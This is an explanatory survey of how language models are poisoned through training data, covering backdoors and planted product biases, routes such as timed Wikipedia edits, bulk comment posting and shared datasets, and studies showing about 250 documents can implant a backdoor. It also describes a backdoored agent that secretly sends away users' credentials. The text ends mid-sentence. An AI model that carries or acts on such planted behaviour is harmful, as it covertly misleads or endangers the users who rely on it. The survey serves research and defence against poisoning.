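# Training data poisoning of language models through product reviews and code backdoors

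## What is training data poisoning, and how does a backdoor differ from a bias?

Training data poisoning is when someone plants text that a developer will later use to train a language model, so that the model behaves as they want. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn most of their abilities from text on the public web, and the developer knows almost none of the people who wrote it. A planted text, called a poisoned document, can be a product review, a forum answer, a code file or a page of technical documentation, and nothing in it needs to look hostile.

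An attacker may want to change the answer every user gets on some subject, for instance by making the model recommend one printer brand over another. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls this belief manipulation. Or the attacker may want a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, string, code pattern or context.

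Both ideas come from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added crafted points to training data to raise a classifier's overall error rate, with no trigger. A single point could raise the error rate in telling two handwritten digits apart from 2–5% to 15–20%. Five years later, in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored road-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign if it carried a certain sticker. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face recognition system with about 50 samples among some 600,000.

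### The training stages and who can reach them

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own kind of data. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. The resulting base model is fluent but hard to use. Almost anyone can contribute to the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or fill their own website with a billion tokens of whatever they like, and that the dataset's size makes it very hard to verify.

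Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It turns the base model into an assistant that writes answers, or into an agent that also carries out actions such as running commands. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers to example requests. These examples are far fewer than the web pages used in pretraining, and of higher quality. Some come from outside the developer's own staff. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that organisations typically depend on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions, and an attacker can be one of the contributors.

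In the next stage, preference training, people compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's preferences. An annotator who corrupts the comparisons can corrupt the trained model. *GREAT* (2025), a study of such backdoors, cites earlier work in which poisoning 1–5% of the data was enough to steer a model. If a developer also trains on ratings from its users, members of the public can corrupt the data too. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that uses only these ratings, in which a few hundred had a measurable effect on the model's behaviour for all users.

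Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises. The model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces attempts that pass. Whoever supplies the tasks can therefore influence what the model learns. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor with about 200 poisoned tasks, without changing the checking program.

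How exposed post-training data is to poisoning depends on the developer. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack at this stage would be more potent but also less practical, since companies often curate the data heavily and check it by hand. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that an outsider cannot tamper with it. This is plausible for a large laboratory, but much less so for a small company that downloads a public set of instructions and fine-tunes someone else's base model on it. Pretraining is still the easiest stage for an outsider to reach, but the planted behaviour must then survive all the later stages.

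### Triggers, payloads and how researchers count success

A backdoor pairs a trigger with a payload, which is what the model does when the trigger is present. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, the trigger was a file path (a file's address on a computer) containing the name of an AI company, and the payload was a command that fetched a script from an attacker's website and ran it. For a coding model, the payload can also be one vulnerable line in otherwise sound code.

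Studies usually state the amount of poison as a share:

*poison rate = poisoned training tokens (or samples) ÷ all training tokens (or samples)*

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data in most of their tests, which is one billion tokens in every trillion. The absolute number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports success with as few as 250 documents, regardless of the model's size.

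The standard measure of a backdoor is also a fraction:

*attack success rate = triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload ÷ all triggered prompts tested*

If researchers put the trigger into 1,000 prompts and the payload appears in 920 of the answers, the rate is 92%. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) generalize this rate in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* by scoring each answer from 0 to 1, which helps when the payload is a matter of degree, such as an insulting tone.

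An attack's reported success rate depends on what the study counts as a success. Hu and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the payload appeared at least once, reasoning that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to work. Their headline figure of roughly 92%, for their largest model, uses this measure, though they report single-attempt rates separately. A model that produced the payload on just 8% of independent attempts would score about 93% by the same measure.

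Researchers report both the attack success rate and the model's performance on clean inputs, which are inputs without the trigger. The success rate alone is weak evidence of an effective backdoor, because a model that produced the payload in response to every input would score 100%, but its users would notice within minutes. A backdoor is dangerous because the model otherwise appears normal. Gu and colleagues include this requirement in their description of the attacker's task. The customer tests the model on held-out data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a target, so a model whose backdoor lowers accuracy too far is never deployed.

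Hu and colleagues' poisoned models would have passed such a check. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, they produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples, and unpoisoned models given the trigger never produced it. Good scores on ordinary tests are therefore no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

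### A planted preference and a planted flaw

Suppose the maker of brand A kettles publishes several thousand made-up reviews, buying guides and forum answers that all rate brand A above brand B for durability. A developer's crawler, a program that collects web pages, picks them up, and the next model trained on those pages favours brand A. Because the bias has no trigger, it affects the answers given to anyone who asks about kettles, however they word the question. Few would recognise it as planted, since a model might also favour brand A because honest reviewers do.

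Suppose a criminal publishes a large number of code samples for handling file uploads. Most are sound, but those that use one little-known software library leave out a safety check. A coding model trained on these samples writes safe upload code for nearly everybody and flawed code for programmers who use that library. A tester who has never heard of the library could run thousands of prompts without finding the flaw. Anyone who does find the pattern has much clearer evidence that something is wrong than the kettle buyer has, because the flaw appears only when the library is used.

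Backdoors and biases need different measurements. Belief manipulation has no triggered prompts to count, so Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to two answers, one favouring the planted product and one favouring its rival. They counted a success when the answer favouring the planted product was more probable. An unpoisoned model may well favour that product already, so only the change from that baseline is due to the poisoning.

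The line between a backdoor and a bias is somewhat blurry, because a trigger can be a subject as well as a string. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoned fine-tuning data made a model answer as if it had received a hidden instruction, such as one to describe Joe Biden negatively. This would look like a bias to people who ask about Biden, and everyone else would never see it. A useful question in such cases is how many users would meet the condition by accident, since shoppers often name brands but almost never type a rare string of symbols by chance.

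### What people confuse with poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative models by whether the attacker controls the training data, the documents the model is given during use, the model's parameters, or only the queries. Data poisoning requires control of some of the training data.

In **prompt injection**, an attacker types an instruction into the model or hides it in something the model will read during a task, such as a web page or an email. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Prompt injection doesn't change the model and can succeed against one that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor trigger has no effect on such a model. An attacker can combine the two methods. In another set-up tested by Hu and colleagues, the attacker plants the backdoor in pretraining and later places the trigger,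 a string of rare characters, in material that the agent will read.

**Poisoned retrieval** is the easiest to mistake for planted training data, especially with products. Many chatbots fetch web pages or documents when asked a question and base their answer on them. A seller who gets a flattering page into those results changes the answer without changing the model. This can work as soon as a search engine lists the page, and it stops working when the page disappears or drops out of the results. Poisoned training text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, which may be many months later, but the effect then stays in that model even if every planted page is gone.

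Turning search off is a rough test of whether a model's preference comes from retrieval or from its parameters. A preference that remains is in the parameters, though it may have come from legitimate training data. The literature does not always separate retrieval from training. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, lists attacks on retrieval systems under the same heading as poisoned training data. The same fake review can also affect a model both ways, as a search result this month and as training text a year later.

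**Edited weights** can change a model's behaviour without any planted text. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and somebody with access to them can alter them directly or offer a doctored model for download. Fendley and colleagues call tampering with the model or its training procedure "model poisoning" and point out that researchers use "poisoning" alone both for this and for tampering with data. The difference matters to a defender because inspecting the training set won't reveal changes that a supplier made to the finished model.

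**Accidental insecurity** can arise without an attacker. Public code contains many weaknesses, and a model trained on it reproduces some of them, so a vulnerable suggestion is not in itself a sign of poisoning. A better sign would be markedly more flaws when the prompt includes a certain element than when it doesn't, with the programming task held constant. Even that would not establish the cause. In tests, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects, but the results leave open why this happened.

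### Who might do it

Technical papers tend to specify what an attacker can access but not who the attacker is. Hu and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can contribute up to 0.1% of the pretraining documents and knows nothing about the model. Zhang and colleagues come closer to describing a motive, naming product promotion as a possible goal of belief manipulation. Any account of which kinds of people would attack which stage of training is therefore partly inference.

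| Attacker | What it wants | Stages within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | More recommendations for its own product, fewer for a rival's | Pretraining, through reviews and web pages; preference training, where the developer learns from user ratings |
| Criminal | Vulnerable code or hostile commands on other people's machines | Pretraining, through web pages and public code; fine-tuning, through datasets uploaded for others to use |
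| State | Access to chosen targets, or favourable answers on political subjects | The same public routes; any later stage if it can recruit an employee or put pressure on a developer |
| Insider at a developer | Money, sabotage, or the aims of any of the others | Whichever stages the job gives access to, possibly the weights as well |

The real cases NIST lists involve older systems. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's filter, somebody fed altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and in 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. These systems all kept learning from new input after release, so an attacker could soon see whether the attempt had worked. Someone who plants text for pretraining has to wait for a future model and may never learn whether the text got into the training data.

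This may explain why official assessments sound so different. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it takes control over the training process, while the AI Security Institute stresses that almost anyone can create the necessary content. It is easy to write a poisoned document but hard to be sure that a developer will train on it, unless the attacker works there. Chen and colleagues kept their attack to 50 samples or fewer with such an insider in mind, since one compromised member of the data collection team would then be enough.

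## How can an outsider get text into a model's training data?

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could place samples in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this with little money and no inside knowledge. Both rely on getting the attacker's content into the dataset at a moment when nobody is checking it.

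### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Large image datasets usually contain web addresses and captions instead of the pictures, since storing and sharing billions of pictures is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the dataset came out. In the meantime, some site owners stop paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy a lapsed name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million captioned images each.

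To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only an error message. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method, and found only a domain speculator showing advertisements.

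The expired-domain attack matters less for text. Many text datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores web pages themselves, so someone who buys an expired domain can't alter the pages already archived. The buyer could fill the site with new text and wait for the next crawl, but the site would be no more certain to be included than any other.

The Wikipedia method needs only brief control of a page. Developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia, which its operator makes twice a month, rather than on the live site. The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a regular order, at a speed that hardly changes from one copy to the next. An attacker can therefore predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made shortly before the article is copied stays in the copy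 even if they remove it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits themselves, that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the copy. They based this on the error in their predictions and the time volunteers had taken to undo edits over 18 months. Somebody who edited every article once could have altered about 6.5% of the English Wikipedia. They concede that bans and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker well below that. However, a persistent attacker could try the same article several times. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

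But Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus, so altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would change about 0.004% of that corpus. About 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl.

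### Comments on other people's websites

Graf and colleagues looked for a route into this much larger body of text and settled on comment sections. A comment puts the attacker's text on a website that somebody else owns, and software can post comments in bulk. To reach a training set, the page must take comments, the comment must still be there after software has reduced the page to plain text, and the page must get through the filters that developers use to discard poor material. The researchers estimated these probabilities and multiplied them:

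*P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)*

They searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release for signs of comment software and found it on 3.4% of them. For the later steps, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3. The table applies their rates to 100,000 crawled pages.

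| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comment software | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocklists) | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let 5.5% of pages through, so the overall success rate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) In the AI Security Institute's experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages.

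Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who went only to pages with comments would need to post only about 6,300 times. But in a larger count from the same crawl, just 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software (23%) let people post without creating an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000.

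The filters did little to single out the planted text. They kept 5.5% of poisoned pages and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so most of the poisoned pages they removed would have been removed anyway. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment changes little of a page.

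The researchers point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit because it assumes the attacker posts on every page in the archive that takes comments. For a smaller attacker, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the archive. By the same arithmetic, 250 documents would take about 3,800 timed Wikipedia edits, before any filtering. The attacker would have to make all of those edits within about a day on a closely watched site, while comments can accumulate for months on thousands of sites with nothing to connect them.

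All these figures come from simulation. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers posted only to a copy of WordPress, the most common comment software, on their own machines. The 3.4% could be too high, because a site with comment software may still block a bot's comment using spam defences on its server, which a stored page doesn't show. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, whereas a real attacker can't know which pages the next crawl will cover. Dolma 3 is also only one pipeline, and commercial laboratories may use other crawlers and filters, which could make the attacker's odds much better or worse.

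The exact percentage is therefore very uncertain, but even if the true probability were ten times lower, the attacker would need about 63,000 comments, which is still feasible with automated posting. Models for smaller languages may be more exposed than English ones. Graf and colleagues suspect that an attacker could more easily saturate a language with little text online. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, whose smaller editions are often easier to poison.

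### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying online advertisements doesn't get a company's promotional text into training data, even though advertising networks place the text on thousands of sites. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages, they found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a script fetches the advertisement only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

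Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Three quarters of the ad slots now held an advertisement in an isolated frame, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. A few slots did add text to the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. The test left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, which may well reach a training set like any other text because publishers put them into the page themselves.

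Planted text may also have to survive rewriting. Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, on pages that had already passed the filters. They used the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' experiments:

| What the poison was meant to do | What had to survive | Documents in which it did |
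|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer a trigger with gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Make the model repeat its instructions after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Make the model give harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Make the model prefer one company or product to another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of the documents, but without the trigger, a model has nothing to associate them with, and the backdoor is lost. Product claims survive much more often than backdoors because rewriting is meant to preserve meaning, and "brand A is more reliable than brand B" is an ordinary claim. At their survival rate of 65.3%, an attacker would have to try about 290,000 pages instead of 190,000 to get 250 claims into the dataset. It's unclear whether 250 would be enough, since that number comes from experiments with backdoors. A backdoor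 triggered by an ordinary subject, such as the name of a software library, might survive rewriting better than one triggered by a strange string, but the test didn't include a backdoor of that kind.

### Shared code, datasets and adapters

Coding models learn from public code, which anyone can publish. For example, the well-known research dataset CodeSearchNet consists of functions from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Attackers can put poisoned files in their own projects without anyone's approval, but changes to a popular project need its maintainers' approval. The chance that such a file reaches a training set is much less clear than for a comment. Graf and colleagues' estimate doesn't apply to code, because developers often collect code separately from web pages and select it by other criteria, such as its licence.

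Shared fine-tuning datasets are a more direct route. Sites such as Hugging Face host large numbers of them, and many people train on what they download without changing it, as researchers routinely do. *LLM Hypnosis*, for example, used a public preference dataset from Hugging Face as its ordinary user feedback. An attacker who uploads a useful dataset with a few poisoned examples in it only needs to attract users, with no crawler or web filter to get past.

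Those users may not check what they download. Two of the older face datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied come with checksums, which are short codes for detecting changes to a file. Among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified the checksums. Checksums offer limited protection anyway, since they can expose a later change but not poison that was in the dataset from the start.

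An attacker can also train and share a poisoned adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises an existing model, for example in one programming language. People share adapters much as they share datasets. The attacker chooses all the adapter's training data, so the poison is certain to be included, and the person who downloads the adapter normally never sees that data. However, the attacker can't be sure that anybody will install it. An adapter also has a smaller reach, since it affects only the people and companies that use it, while a poisoned web page could affect every user of a commercial chatbot.

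### User ratings

Chatbot users can't normally write the model's training examples, but their ratings can influence which of its own answers it learns to repeat. In the attack from *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker words a request so that the model gives either a true or a false answer, more or less at random, and then approves only the false ones. Training on these ratings makes the false answer more likely, even when another user asks an ordinary question.

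The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. In the first test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement. It chose a false description of an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the requests. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

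Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the model reverted to its pre-poisoning answers about both the animal and the news, even with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of the answers contained false content.

By contrast, with just 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its programs, using a setting that turns off the check on whether a program has connected to the genuine server. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. By that reasoning, ratings might make a model prefer one of two familiar brands more easily than they could introduce an unknown one, but the experiments didn't include brands.

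Even with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The training method seems to matter more than dilution by honest ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* calls the results of a second common method comparable, but for the invented animal they were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open questions.

The researchers also simulated the whole feedback process, so their experiments don't show how a commercial developer would select or filter its users' ratings. They did test the first half of the attack on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, which gave the false answer 43% of the time when they asked it to choose at random. So a more capable model will also produce the answers that the attacker wants to approve. Only its developer could test whether enough of the attacker's ratings would then reach its training data.

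### Open campaigns against crawlers

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to help poison training data by hiding links on their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of poisoned text. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, relays a report by the technology site *The Register*, whose anonymous source described the material as computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The source also said that the project's members work for major American AI companies. On their website, the members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to damage it.

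There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has changed any model. When it launched, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many websites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the material. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives no example of a damaged model and notes that companies filter and review their data before training.

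Planting many unrelated bugs in code may also be a weak method. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a great deal of random error in their training data, and that tiny amounts of poison work when someone has designed them to produce a particular mistake. Unrelated bugs may be closer to random error. Developers also have reason to filter out poor code whether or not anyone is attacking them.

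Other tools, known as tarpits, lead unwanted crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages. They mainly serve to waste the crawler's time and computing power, although some of the text could end up in a dataset. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article on the technology site MakeUseOf, says that the internet company Cloudflare offers a tarpit and that large publishers use it. It also says OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but this doesn't show that any have succeeded.

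One campaign did have a visible effect, though probably not through training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a while, the AI-written summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the false claim to people who asked whether he was dead. The claim was about a very recent event and later disappeared from the answers, which fits poisoned retrieval much better than a change to the model. AdNews, however, presents the case as a language model absorbing planted information.

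## How many poisoned documents does an attack need?

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack mainly as a share of the training data (the poison rate), such as the 0.1% in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are much safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. At 1,680 tokens per document, a 0.1% share would take about 7,000 poisoned documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, it would take about six million.

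Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They point out that Zhang and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so those results couldn't show whether extra clean text dilutes the poison. It might, but larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, so they might pick up a planted behaviour from a smaller share of poisoned text. Anthropic, which took part in the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also calls fixed percentages unrealistic because they lead researchers to test volumes of poison that would probably never exist.

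### 250 documents at every size tested

The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

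The trigger was a short string and the payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this payload partly because they could measure it in a base model, without post-training. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the continuations. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

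With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, no attack succeeded. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, but no number in between was tested.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison rate for the largest model was:

*250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens*

*420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or about 0.00016%*

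The table repeats this calculation for each size and compares it with the number of documents that a 0.1% share would require.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

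The models also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through training, a large model had seen as many poisoned documents as a small one and over 20 times as much clean text, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both.

To see whether this was specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

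They then gave the same dose of poison to copies saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poison. A batch is the group of samples that a model processes before each update of its weights. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. When the researchers put more poison into each batch, the model needed more of it overall, perhaps because it takes a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The near-constant figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training, and the number can be very different for others.

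### Number and share in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the researchers could vary the amount of clean data much more widely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the attack success rate. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

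They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

*attack success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)*

Here n is the total number of samples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned sample makes the exponent a tenth smaller, which pushes the success rate towards 100%. The size of the dataset matters much less. By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs only about a sixth more poisoned samples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. The formula is too rough to predict the actual number needed, since it gives 32 poisoned samples for 80% success in a dataset of 1,000, fewer than the experiments required. A separate formula, fitted to the Pythia results, doesn't include the size of the dataset.

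Training settings had a larger effect than clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. With Llama, poisoned samples worked best when scattered through the training data and mostly failed when placed at the start, because later training on clean data gradually undid their effect. An outside attacker controls neither the learning rate nor the data order, and so can't know in advance how many poisoned samples will be needed.

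*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar test with a more harmful payload. The researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to work as an agent that secretly sends away the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

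No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the experiment is weak evidence about much larger datasets. This attack also needed around ten times as many poisoned examples as the German backdoor in GPT-3.5. Its more complicated payload may be one reason, though the two studies also used different models, training methods and standards of success.

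Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. In one case, four training runs used the same data but different random seeds. They ended with almost the same training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 produced the payload on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 among those trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. This hardly constrains attacks on pretraining, where clean text always vastly outnumbers poisoned text, but it matters to someone poisoning a small fine-tuning dataset.

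### Twenty samples in a code dataset

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write short descriptions of what code does. Programmers use these summaries when they review each other's changes, so a backdoored model could mislead them by describing malicious code as harmless. The trigger was an added line of code that has no effect when the program runs, and the payload was a fixed, innocent-sounding sentence.

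Researchers fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, on Java functions from CodeSearchNet. In the main test of dataset size, they used 20 poisoned samples because half of the projects in that dataset contribute at least 20 functions, so a single compromised project could supply all of them.

The study's best-known claim is that 20 poisoned samples out of 454,451, or 0.004%, successfully implant a backdoor. This is true only in a weak sense. The backdoor often worked in a training set of 300,000 samples but rarely in the full dataset, as these attack success rates show:

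| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 samples | CodeT5, 454,451 samples | CodeT5+, 300,000 samples | CodeT5+, 454,451 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same line every time | 82.9% | 2.2% | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| A line that varies within a pattern | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| A different line each time, written by a model | under 2% | 0% | 49.3% | 0.02% |

PLBART never produced the payload in the tests with 100,000 to 300,000 samples, so the researchers did not try it on the full dataset.

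In these results, the number of poisoned samples needed wasn't strictly constant, since adding about 50% more clean data almost removed the backdoor. The share needed wasn't constant either. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the attack failed completely in a dataset of 10,000 samples, which contained one poisoned sample. At the same rate in a dataset of 200,000, which contained 20, all three kinds of trigger worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+.

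In the smaller dataset, nine poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80% in most cases. In a dataset of 300,000, 20 gave a similar rate with the best combination of model and trigger, although matching the smaller dataset's proportion of poisoned samples would have taken 270. The number needed seems to grow with the dataset, but much more slowly. Twenty is probably close to the threshold at these sizes, which would explain why the results vary so much.

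Smaller batches made the attack much more effective. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the average success rate fell from over 80% with one sample per batch to under 5% with 32. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clean samples in a larger batch dilute a poisoned sample's effect on the update. But larger batches also mean fewer updates. With 10,000 samples and ten passes through the data, a model gets 100,000 updates at a batch size of 1 and about 3,100 at a batch size of 32. PLBART's ordinary summaries became very poor at the larger size, so some of the apparent protection may come from the model learning less overall. Large batches are not a dependable defence, since the German backdoor in Pythia worked with batches of 1,024.

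Attacks also worked better when the trigger line had six to ten extra tokens than when it had one to five. For CodeT5+ at a poison rate of 0.05%, the average success rate was 29.6% with the longer triggers and 2.4% with the shorter ones. Small differences in length had no significant effect.

Rare tokens also helped the attacker. The researchers built triggers around 96 words, each of which appeared in 0.1% to 1% of the training samples. Rarer words tended to give higher success rates, but the relationship was weak and statistically significant for only two of the three models. Symbols that never occurred in the clean data, such as emojis, were more consistently effective. They beat the average in 17 of 18 tests and almost never set off the backdoor by accident. Such a symbol appears only in the poisoned samples, so the model learns no other use for it.

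### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, asked whether a larger model learns more from the same poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. They designed the datasets around three threat models:

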